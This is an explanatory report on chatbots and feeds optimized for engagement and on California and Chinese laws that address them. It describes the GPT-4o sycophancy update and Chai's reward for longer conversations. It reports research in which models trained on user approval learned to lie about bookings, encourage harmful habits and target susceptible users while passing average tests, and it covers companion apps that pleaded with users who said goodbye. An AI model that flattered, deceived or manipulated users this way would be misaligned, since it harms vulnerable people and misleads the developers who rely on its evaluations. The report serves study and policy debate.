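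Vagueness is another risk. The Ninth Circuit said that SB 976 might have been vague if it had only prohibited "addictive" algorithms, and upheld it partly because the definition doesn't depend on that word. "Engagement" is clearer than "addictive", but a legislature would still have to decide whether it includes survey answers, or a formula in which watch time is one of twenty terms. A list of forbidden metrics would solve that problem, but it would give companies a reason to look for metrics that aren't on it.

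If a law banned optimizing for engagement, the state would also have to prove what the company was maximizing. YouTube says it optimizes for long-term satisfaction, which does not affect whether SB 976 covers its feed. But YouTube could begin a defense against such a ban with that statement, and prosecutors would need internal documents to rebut it.

A law that combined the two conditions would therefore probably be safer under the First Amendment than a law with only one, because it would apply only to personalized feeds that maximize engagement, but it would also be harder to enforce. AB 1709 can be read as combining them by requiring prosecutors to prove that a particular feed was intended to maximize engagement. It can also be read as the legislature declaring that every addictive feed is exploitative, in which case the words about engagement add little and the law works like SB 976.

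Courts may soon have to choose between these readings. Meta, Google and TikTok sued over AB 1709 on November 4, 2026. EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* reports that they again claim a First Amendment right to curate and distribute speech. The companies could win exemptions for some feeds by proving what those feeds are designed to maximize, but they would have to show a court their metrics.

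## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and training on user approval

A court or regulator can ask to see a social media company's ranking formula, but a chatbot's objective is set mostly in training, which companies rarely describe. OpenAI partly described its training in the spring of 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days.

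### How thumbs entered the reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the finished model behaves, much as ranking weights shape a feed, but OpenAI has not published them.

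The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user with no savings might ask ChatGPT to assess her plan to quit her job and sell candles.

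| Answer | Primary score | Chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her that she has no savings | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Calls the plan brave and brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 |

reward = primary score + w · P(thumbs-up)

The warning gets the higher reward until w, the weight on approval, passes 0.5. Above that, training favors the flattery, even though it still scores lower on the primary signal and nobody at the company asked for it. Engineers could fix such a mistake in a feed by changing the weight back, but a model that has already learned to flatter will keep doing so until the company retrains or replaces it.

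Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people tend to give it right after reading a response, long before they know whether, say, the candles in their business plan will sell. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

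### Why the tests didn't stop the launch

OpenAI's offline tests, which run without live users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that these users were also more likely to come back each day.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The same kind of rating was also used in training, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well on the test.

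Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, thought this one's behavior felt slightly off. But they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users.

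Managers trusted good metrics over a few testers' unease. Favoring metrics is often sensible, because a handful of employees may have unusual tastes. But here the testers were the only check that didn't depend on users' immediate approval or on tests that had left out sycophancy. OpenAI later said it had made the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI says the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which compares OpenAI's public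 statements with its actions, followed a newspaper article about chatbot conversations that had sent people "spiraling".

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behavior even when A/B results look good. Both promises concern the decision to release a model. For training, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". YouTube makes a similar claim about its recommender, and neither company has defined satisfaction precisely enough for an outsider to check the claim.

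The Times also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT gave employees a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that managers can set a usage target after their company has publicly regretted relying too much on users' approval, though it doesn't show that anyone trained a model to bring people back.

### Four routes for engagement

Engagement can influence an assistant through an explicit reward, users' feedback, the launch metric and features of the product around the model. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical description that a company could truthfully give in each case.

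| Route | Example | How the company might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward | Training on whether people send another message | We train for longer conversations |
| User feedback | Training on thumbs-up ratings | We train for answers that people like |
| Launch metric | Releasing the version that brings most people back | We check that updates are useful |
| Product features | Memory, reminders and suggested follow-up questions | We help people continue where they left off |

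A statement of what a model is trained to do would list engagement only if the model were explicitly rewarded for it. According to OpenAI's disclosures, the GPT-4o update involved user feedback and a favorable A/B test, and memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. If a regulator had asked that April whether OpenAI was training the model to maximize engagement, the company apparently could have truthfully answered no.

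The launch metric can increase engagement substantially even if training never rewards engagement. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its assistant each month, and their effects on daily use vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The best of the 20 will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 0.9%. If the team releases that version each month and the gains last, daily use rises by about 12% in a year. Each version might have been trained only to be helpful, but the team has selected the interpretations of helpfulness that most increased use.

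Product features are the easiest of these to see but can be hard to classify. Memory, for example, can both save a user time and deepen her attachment. Follow-up questions are hard to classify for a different reason. An offer to continue at the end of an answer could come from training, the system prompt or separate software that suggests what to ask next, and a rule limited to training would cover only the first.

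### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai, a companion app, has documented an explicit engagement reward in unusual detail. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a smaller model on users' behavior to predict whether a person would keep chatting after a given reply. In the simplest version, a reply was labeled engaging if the user answered it and not engaging if it was the last one before the user left.

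The chatbot wrote four possible replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted chance of keeping the conversation going:

R(reply) = P(user continues | conversation so far, reply)

The reward model selected for engagement without changing the chatbot itself. An inspector who examined only the chatbot would have found a model trained on fiction and missed the reward model.

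In live A/B tests, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A 30-day test compared chatbots using three versions of the reward with a chatbot that didn't use it.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 of every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best reward raised that number to about 13.

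The reward that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A law against training chatbots to prolong conversations would still have let Chai use the second reward, which had twice the effect on retention. That reward also seems fairly harmless, since it mainly removes replies users would have rejected. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was better off. They assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer, and treated longer conversations as a sign of success.

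### Training on simulated users' approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem like a safer reward than conversation length because users give them deliberately. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer optimizes for such ratings much harder than OpenAI apparently did. They had language models play the users and rate the answers, then repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta, on those ratings.

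The experiment had four settings:

- In a therapy-like conversation, people wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it.
- In a booking task, the software failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.
- When people were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the risks.
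- On political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

The harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds of training. The simulated users were unusually easy to please, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from details about their lives and gave everyone else proper advice.

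A hypothetical example shows how encouraging only susceptible users can raise a model's approval rate. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and 70% of users, susceptible or not, approve of a candid answer. An encouraging answer gets approval from 95% of susceptible users but only 20% of others. A model that is always candid then gets 70% approval, one that always encourages gets 21.5%, and one that encourages only susceptible users gets 70.5%. A manager reading the A/B test would see a slight improvement over the candid model. In April 2025, 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users was 10 million people.

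Countermeasures helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, making up as much as three quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk people out of traveling instead. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little after training on approval, and not at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. OpenAI's promised sycophancy tests would therefore need to include conversations with vulnerable people, because the problem might not show up in average scores.

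Real users may be less gullible than simulated ones, and no company is known to have trained a major assistant this way. The models were also tiny by today's standards, though a model three times as large learned to manipulate users too. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective. The targeting result is probably the most useful one for a regulator, because it doesn't depend on most people being easy to fool.

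Paid raters offer some protection. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users do the rating, the model can tailor its answer to the person rating it.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for manipulation in products people were already using. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Two researchers classified the replies.

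On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some characters complained that the user was leaving too soon or said they would suffer if the user left. Others hinted at a secret or pretended to hold the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run as a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

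De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast with Flourish as evidence that a company's aims influence its chatbot. That is plausible, but the audit can't establish what caused the pleading. A character might plead because its developer rewarded longer conversations, because someone wrote it a clingy personality, or because people in novels plead. Chai, which had published its engagement reward two years earlier, had the lowest rate of the five.

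The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They asked 1,161 adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which each person received one of six replies at random. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the plain farewell did, but by less. A second experiment found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a 5-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

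Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back, and in about three quarters of them the person had repeated that they wanted to leave. Chai's simplest label would have counted each of those messages as a sign that the chatbot's reply was engaging, so a model trained on such labels could learn to annoy people who are trying to leave.

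### What developers promise

OpenAI's main promise is in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that the Spec's "No other objectives" section commits the company to optimizing answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Because this promise is about training, it is more relevant here than a rule against flattery. But OpenAI can decide for itself what counts as "non-beneficial".

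The promise also covers less than a user might assume. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The company's other statements also allow for retention as a goal. In August 2025 it wrote that it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. But it said it also paid attention to whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and Chai could give the same reason for its 30-day test.

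OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized Model Spec on October 29, 2026, with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that pleads with people to stay is hard to reconcile with that value. The new version also has a section on how a model should use memories and other context to understand what someone wants.

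In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. One passage he quotes warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which comes close to describing the GPT-4o update. The same passage warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. An assistant that ended a lonely user's conversation for his own good would go against that second warning, so the Spec asks the model to help people reflect and leave the choice to them. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples are too easy to teach a model what to do in difficult cases like this one.

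Anthropic makes a comparable promise in its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude. The constitution says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character with OpenAI's on rules. It is easier to hold a company to a rule than to a description of character, but neither company's document states how much weight users' approval gets in training or which metrics launch decisions depend on.

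### What would show a breach

A clingy or flattering answer would not be enough to show that a company had broken such a promise. OpenAI accepts that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec and that training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, which the company treats as a serious bug. The GPT-4o update fits that description, since the Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update.

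In March 2026 OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and reported that newer models complied more often. The scenarios are useful for finding bad answers, but they test the model's behavior, while the promise about revenue and time concerns the company's aims. A model could pass every scenario even if its developer had chosen it over ten others because it brought the most people back.

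An investigator would therefore need different evidence for each route. An explicit reward would show up in the training code and labels. To examine user feedback, she could give the reward model pairs of answers, one candid and one flattering, and count how often it scored the flattering one higher. For product features, she could ask what the company measured when it tested them.

The best evidence about launch decisions would come from cases in which a new version brought more users back each day but fewer users said in surveys that it had helped them. Managers who released one such version may have had another good reason, such as fewer factual errors. But if they released the new version in 35 of 40 such cases, it would be difficult to believe that their objective was to benefit users. This evidence is available only if the company runs the surveys and keeps the records, and no voluntary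 promise described here commits it to doing either.

Promises still have some legal force in the United States, because the FTC can treat a false claim about training as deceptive. But a company can rewrite its promises at any time, whereas a legal ban on engagement goals would apply whatever the company promised. OpenAI at least publishes dated versions of the Spec, so people can see when the company removes a promise.

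### Whether the money favors engagement

The usual argument for regulation is that these companies earn more when people use their chatbots more, so they will eventually train their chatbots to increase use. The strength of this argument depends on how a company earns its money.

**Advertising** gives companies the clearest incentive to prolong conversations, because longer ones have room for more ads. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT and said that it did not optimize for time spent in the app. The next month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads, arguing that they would create an incentive to maximize time spent and return visits. The companion apps tested by De Freitas and colleagues are too few to show whether ads lead to more manipulation. PolyBuzz and Talkie had ads at the time and had the highest rates of manipulative replies to goodbyes,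 but Chai also had ads and had the lowest rate of the five.

**Subscriptions**, by contrast, are most profitable when customers talk less and never cancel. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and each answer costs the company half a cent. At 30 answers a day, she costs the company $4.50 a month, and doubling her use would cost another $4.50 without adding revenue. Chai faced a similar cost. Choosing among 16 possible replies instead of 4 lengthened conversations further, but each doubling of the number of replies also doubled the computing cost, so the company stayed with 4. A subscription business has good reason to prefer a reward like Chai's second one, which barely lengthened conversations but greatly improved retention.

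Investors' interest in user counts also encourages companies to seek return visits rather than long ones. Someone who asks one question and someone who talks all night each add one to a weekly count. A target for weekly users is probably less harmful than a target for hours, but it gives a company a reason to send reminders and to end answers with something unfinished. A daily target, like the one the Times reported, strengthens that incentive.

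If people switch to whichever assistant pleases them, a company that trains its model to be candid may lose users to a competitor that doesn't, even if both would prefer a market without flattery. A larger user base may add to this pressure. Irvine and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, so a company with more users can learn faster how to keep them if it uses their data to train such a model.

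Companies can counter that people stay with an assistant they trust. A programmer whose chatbot praises broken code will find out when the code fails, and her employer can buy another product. OpenAI withdrew its update within days even though users in the A/B test had liked it. Chai's results also lend the argument some support. Avoiding replies that people rejected improved retention by 24.7%, and adding the goal of longer conversations raised the improvement only to 30.3%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the extra gain could be chance.

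De Freitas and colleagues tested the argument more directly by showing 1,137 people a companion chatbot's reply to a goodbye and asking whether they would stop using the app. Their intention to quit averaged 46 on a 100-point scale after a neutral reply, 70 after a plea that the chatbot needed the user, and 74 after a reply in which it grabbed the user's arm. A company could therefore lose customers through manipulation that people resent, although the participants were imagining an app rather than leaving a companion they had known for a year.

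But the reply that hinted at one more thing to say, which had kept people talking longest, scored 43, no worse than the neutral reply. Concern for its reputation would push a company to remove the crude tactics and keep the one that works best. Trust also protects people less when they can't easily tell that an answer was bad. The programmer can run her code, but the woman with the candle business may need a year to learn that the praise was worthless, and by then she may not blame the chatbot.

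## Bans on engagement goals in chatbots in the United States and China

OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent, but it can withdraw that promise at any time. California legislators have tried since 2025 to put a similar restriction into law. They removed an engagement clause from one bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed a second. A third bill became law in September 2026, but only after its reference to optimizing engagement was removed. That law instead lists things that a chatbot must not say to children.

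### The clause that SB 243 lost

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025. The bill covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition can include general assistants such as ChatGPT.

The version legislators considered in July, summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), would have protected users of all ages. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent a chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Unpredictable rewards keep people playing slot machines. Similarly, a companion chatbot might be cool towards a user most evenings and affectionate on a few, so that the user keeps coming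 back to find out which it will be.

The Assembly amended the bill on September 4, according to FastDemocracy's *Companion chatbots* (2025), and the version it passed six days later, by 59 votes to 1, no longer contained the clause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13. The final text requires companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might think otherwise. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break, though a company could give this reminder and still train its chatbot to make people ignore it.

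Nobody gave an official reason for dropping the engagement clause. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) says only that the Assembly's amendments significantly narrowed the bill. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, says legislators made substantial changes at the request of industry representatives, but its examples are exemptions for smart speakers and video games. TechNet, a trade association, later wrote that legislators had removed an audit requirement after hearing from industry. Industry pressure is therefore also the most likely reason the engagement clause was dropped, but this is an inference.

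The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group outside the industry, also criticized the clause, arguing that it restricted speech and would have to survive strict scrutiny. The EFF doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify protecting every user, "especially adults", in this way.

The wording was broad. A chatbot that teaches Spanish encourages increased usage when it suggests practicing every day, and most students would welcome that advice. The ban on unpredictable rewards had a similar problem, because a language model's answers vary in quality. Someone who asks for several poems before getting one they love has received a reward after an unpredictable number of attempts. Legislators deleted the clause, although they could have limited it to encouragement that works against what the user wants.

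Some of the bill's supporters then turned against it. KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) reports that they were backing another bill, AB 1064, which would have restricted chatbots for minors more tightly.

### The veto of AB 1064

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. It would also have prohibited optimizing engagement above safety.

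Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He called the interactions it addressed "abhorrent" but feared that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. He promised to work with legislators on a bill the next year that built on SB 243.

He had a point about the words "foreseeably capable". Suppose a chatbot sends minors 10 million messages a day and one in a million encourages self-harm. That is ten such messages a day, which the company can foresee even if it has tested the product carefully. A company that could not reduce the rate to zero might have had to exclude minors altogether.

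The objection is much weaker against a rule on optimization. A company can't guarantee what a language model will write, but it decides what to reward in training and which metrics to use when choosing between versions. It could stop optimizing for engagement without barring teenagers. Newsom could have asked for a bill that kept the engagement clause and relaxed the rest.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored AB 1064. Early in 2026 it joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Child safety groups and others objected to the measure and to how the two organizations had pursued it. Children Now said the text had "numerous loopholes" and limited enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI abandoned the campaign, but two new bills built on the measure's framework.

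### Defining sycophancy by its purpose or effect

The new bills, SB 1119 by Padilla and AB 2023 by Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have required companies to prevent chatbots from being "excessively sycophantic" with children. Both defined a response as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", and as excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy, decisionmaking or choice. The second test comes from California's legal definition of a dark pattern.

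No American chatbot bill came closer than this one to making the optimization objective part of the offense. The word "or" meant that a prosecutor could have won without showing that anybody wanted more engagement. If OpenAI's April 2025 update had kept children talking mainly by flattering them, the company could not have defended itself by saying it had only trained on thumbs-up ratings.

But a prosecutor would have had trouble applying the word "primary". Suppose a chatbot tells a girl that her first short story is wonderful, and she feels proud, writes another and spends an extra hour with the chatbot. The praise has both encouraged her to write and increased her use of the product, and it is hard to say which effect is primary. An experiment could help by comparing children who get such praise with children who get honest but kind criticism. If the second group wrote as many stories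 and felt as confident, but used the chatbot less, then the praise mainly added engagement.

Some evidence suggests that flattery has this effect. The Assembly committee cites a study by Stanford computer scientists, published in *Science* in March 2026, in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. They also trusted such an AI more and were more eager to use it again, so people may use a company's chatbot less if it removes the flattery.

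Business groups criticized the definition. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called it subjective and asked legislators to prohibit "specific, identifiable conduct" instead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, thought it too vague to comply with and possibly unconstitutional. The committee suggested that Padilla might wish to clarify the definition.

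The coalition's complaint is partly fair. Under the definition, two chatbots could give a child the same compliment and only one would break the law, because of how its developer had trained it. An engineer reading the conversation couldn't tell which, but the engineer's employer could, because it has the training records and test results. The definition was easier to apply to a company's decisions than to a single sentence, and a clearer version might have said that it applied to those decisions.

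The definition was still in SB 1119 at the committee hearing on July 1 but was gone by the time the legislature passed the bill on August 31. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 2023, were by then also authors on SB 1119. The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4 (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Newsom signed it on September 10, the same day as the state's new law on addictive social media features.

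### What Adam's Law bans

SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from doing any of 14 things with users under 18. Several are ways to keep a child talking or coming back:

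- "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently"
- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- using excessive praise or flattery that is "disproportionate to the context"

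The industry got its list of conduct, but the item on flattery is imprecise. Companies will have to guess how much praise is proportionate for a 12-year-old's poem. The new wording is broader than the old definition because it covers flattery unrelated to engagement, but narrower because it leaves out validation without praise. For example, a chatbot might keep telling a teenager that her wish to stop seeing her friends is sensible. The old definition could have covered this if the agreement mainly kept her talking. Under the new one, a prosecutor would have to find another item on the list that fits.

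The default settings limit engagement more directly. From July 2027, a child can use a chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Notifications are off, and so is memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults.

The time limits give companies less commercial reason to train chatbots for very long conversations. The committee's 2025 analysis put average use of Character.AI, a popular companion app, at around two hours a day, so a two-hour limit would have affected a large share of its users. Character.AI has since announced a ban on users under 18. But the limits don't affect a company that judges its product by how often users return each day. A child who visits six times a day for ten minutes each time uses only half of the allowance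 and counts as a success on that metric.

The schedule also appears to leave a gap. Adam's Law repeals SB 243's requirement that chatbots remind minors every three hours to take a break. The repeal has no delayed date, so it would normally take effect in January 2027, six months before the new safeguards start.

### Whether the law can reach training

Adam's Law, like the chatbot article in Europe's proposed KIDS Act, doesn't expressly address what a company rewards in training, but two of its provisions could be relevant to those rewards.

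The first is the duty to take reasonable measures. A company might reward longer conversations in training and so raise the share of goodbyes that its chatbot answers with pleading from 1% to 20%. If it then added a filter that blocked nine in ten of the pleas, 2% of goodbyes would still get one. The company could argue that such an effective filter is a reasonable measure. A prosecutor could answer that, without the reward in training, the same filter would have left only 0.1%. A company can hardly call its precautions reasonable when its own training caused most of the behavior they are meant to stop.

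The second is a privacy rule that lets a company use personal information gathered from a child through the chatbot only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining the service the child requested, protecting safety and complying with the law. Training a model on children's conversations to predict what will bring them back doesn't seem necessary for any of these. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked legislators to ban all training on children's conversations. Without an explicit ban, companies will probably argue that training is part of maintaining the service, or remove identifying details so that the data no longer counts as personal. They could also train on adults' conversations and give children the resulting chatbot.

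Adam's Law separately bans dark patterns, but only in the design of the safety features and controls it requires. The ban would cover a parental switch that is hard to find, but not a clingy reply. State attorneys general had used the term more broadly in a December 2025 letter to AI companies, which described sycophancy itself as a dark pattern.

The same letter, signed by 42 attorneys general, asked companies to separate decisions about model safety from "revenue optimization" and to tie managers' performance metrics to safety, not only to growth or revenue. It also asked them to publish the changes they make to training when they discover sycophantic outputs. These requests apply to launch decisions and training much more directly than a list of forbidden phrases does, but Adam's Law requires none of the three.

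Companies must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures against any they find. A modification is substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. An update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering in April 2025 would arguably qualify, but OpenAI didn't expect that effect when it released the update. A company that thinks it has made only small improvements may decide that it doesn't need a new assessment.

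Independent auditors will check compliance, beginning by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. They are entitled to all documents reasonably necessary for their work, which should include training records if they are investigating why a chatbot keeps urging children to stay in a conversation. The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit report. The attorney general will get a longer summary and can request the full report for cause, but the company may remove trade secrets and could well claim that its reward formula is one.

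Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. This spares startups a large expense, but it probably also exempts many specialized companion apps, the kind of product in which De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to users who said goodbye.

A public prosecutor can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 500,000 children could therefore bring a penalty of $2.5 billion, as much as Amazon paid over Prime. Families can also sue for actual harm, but they must show serious distress if the harm is emotional. A teenager who lost half an hour of sleep each night for a year would struggle to meet that standard.

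### Other states and Washington

State legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Several states, including Colorado, Oregon and Washington, based their bills on SB 243. Most of the proposals share its warnings and suicide protocols, and they commonly limit manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors. These limits restore part of the clause that California deleted, but usually without its protection for adults.

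New York's bill S9051B, which builds on the language of AB 1064, the bill Newsom had vetoed, had passed by the time of the July hearing on SB 1119. Two advocacy groups wanted California to copy parts of S9051B, and the committee suggested that this could help Padilla prohibit simulated intimacy, affection and friendship more clearly. Adam's Law bans simulated romance and claims to a special relationship, but still allows a chatbot to present itself as a child's friend.

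In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS reports that several states focused on minors because of that exception. Lonely adults may need protection too, and JCOTS found documented harm among both groups. A state that wanted to restrict engagement goals for everyone would face opposition from both the federal government and the industry.

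Congress can override state laws, which an executive order can't do. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require chatbots to tell minors that they aren't human and to suggest a break after three hours, and would block states from legislating on the same matters. If it passed, companies would surely argue that a state ban on discouraging breaks covers the same matter as the federal requirement to suggest them. If that argument succeeded, children in California could lose the stronger protection and have only the federal reminder to take a break.

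By August 2026 Congress had passed no law on chatbots. The SAFE BOTs Act had only been introduced, while the House had passed a broader bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. The House bill shares an abbreviation with Europe's KIDS Act but is much milder on chatbots. It would require little more than warnings, crisis resources and break reminders. The GUARD Act would go further than California and bar minors from AI companions entirely. As JCOTS describes them, none of these bills would regulate what a chatbot is trained to maximize.

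JCOTS itself recommends that Virginia target design features, for instance by requiring that leaving a chat be no harder than staying. It also wants the default version of a chatbot to be less sycophantic for all users, who could then choose a different version. The commission admits there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population. It favors acting anyway and reviewing the results after a year, because it thinks legislators waited too long for proof about social media. This is reasonable as long as the review can lead to repeal as well as to more rules.

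### China's rules on addictive models

China began regulating this area earlier than the United States. Since 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have prohibited models that induce addiction. It also has a registry where companies file information about their algorithms. In December 2025, it published draft measures on AI that interacts with people in a human-like way.

A ban on addictive models covers the whole system, so a company can't escape it by replacing one feature with another. But officials must still decide when heavy use has become addiction, a difficulty European regulators also have with TikTok. A registry can help if the filings describe what each model is trained to maximize and which metric the company uses to decide whether to release a new version. If a company can write that its algorithm "recommends content users enjoy", the registry has the same weakness as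 the notices platforms publish in Europe.

For companion chatbots, a rule could instead forbid companies to design them with the goal of making users emotionally dependent or replacing human contact. This rule would be easier to apply to a company that advertises an AI girlfriend as better than a real one. It would be much harder to apply to a company whose planning documents mention only monthly retention, even if its most loyal users have stopped seeing their friends. The regulator would need to show that the company knew its retention figures reflected this kind of dependence and kept trying to raise them.

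### Three tests for a companion that asks a user to stay

The American bills and the Chinese rules rely on three different legal tests: whether the chatbot uses a prohibited technique, how it affects users, and what the company's purpose is. The differences are clearest when all three are applied to the same conversation. A lonely 16-year-old tells his companion chatbot at 11 p.m. that he is going to bed, and it replies that it feels lonely without him and asks him to stay a little longer.

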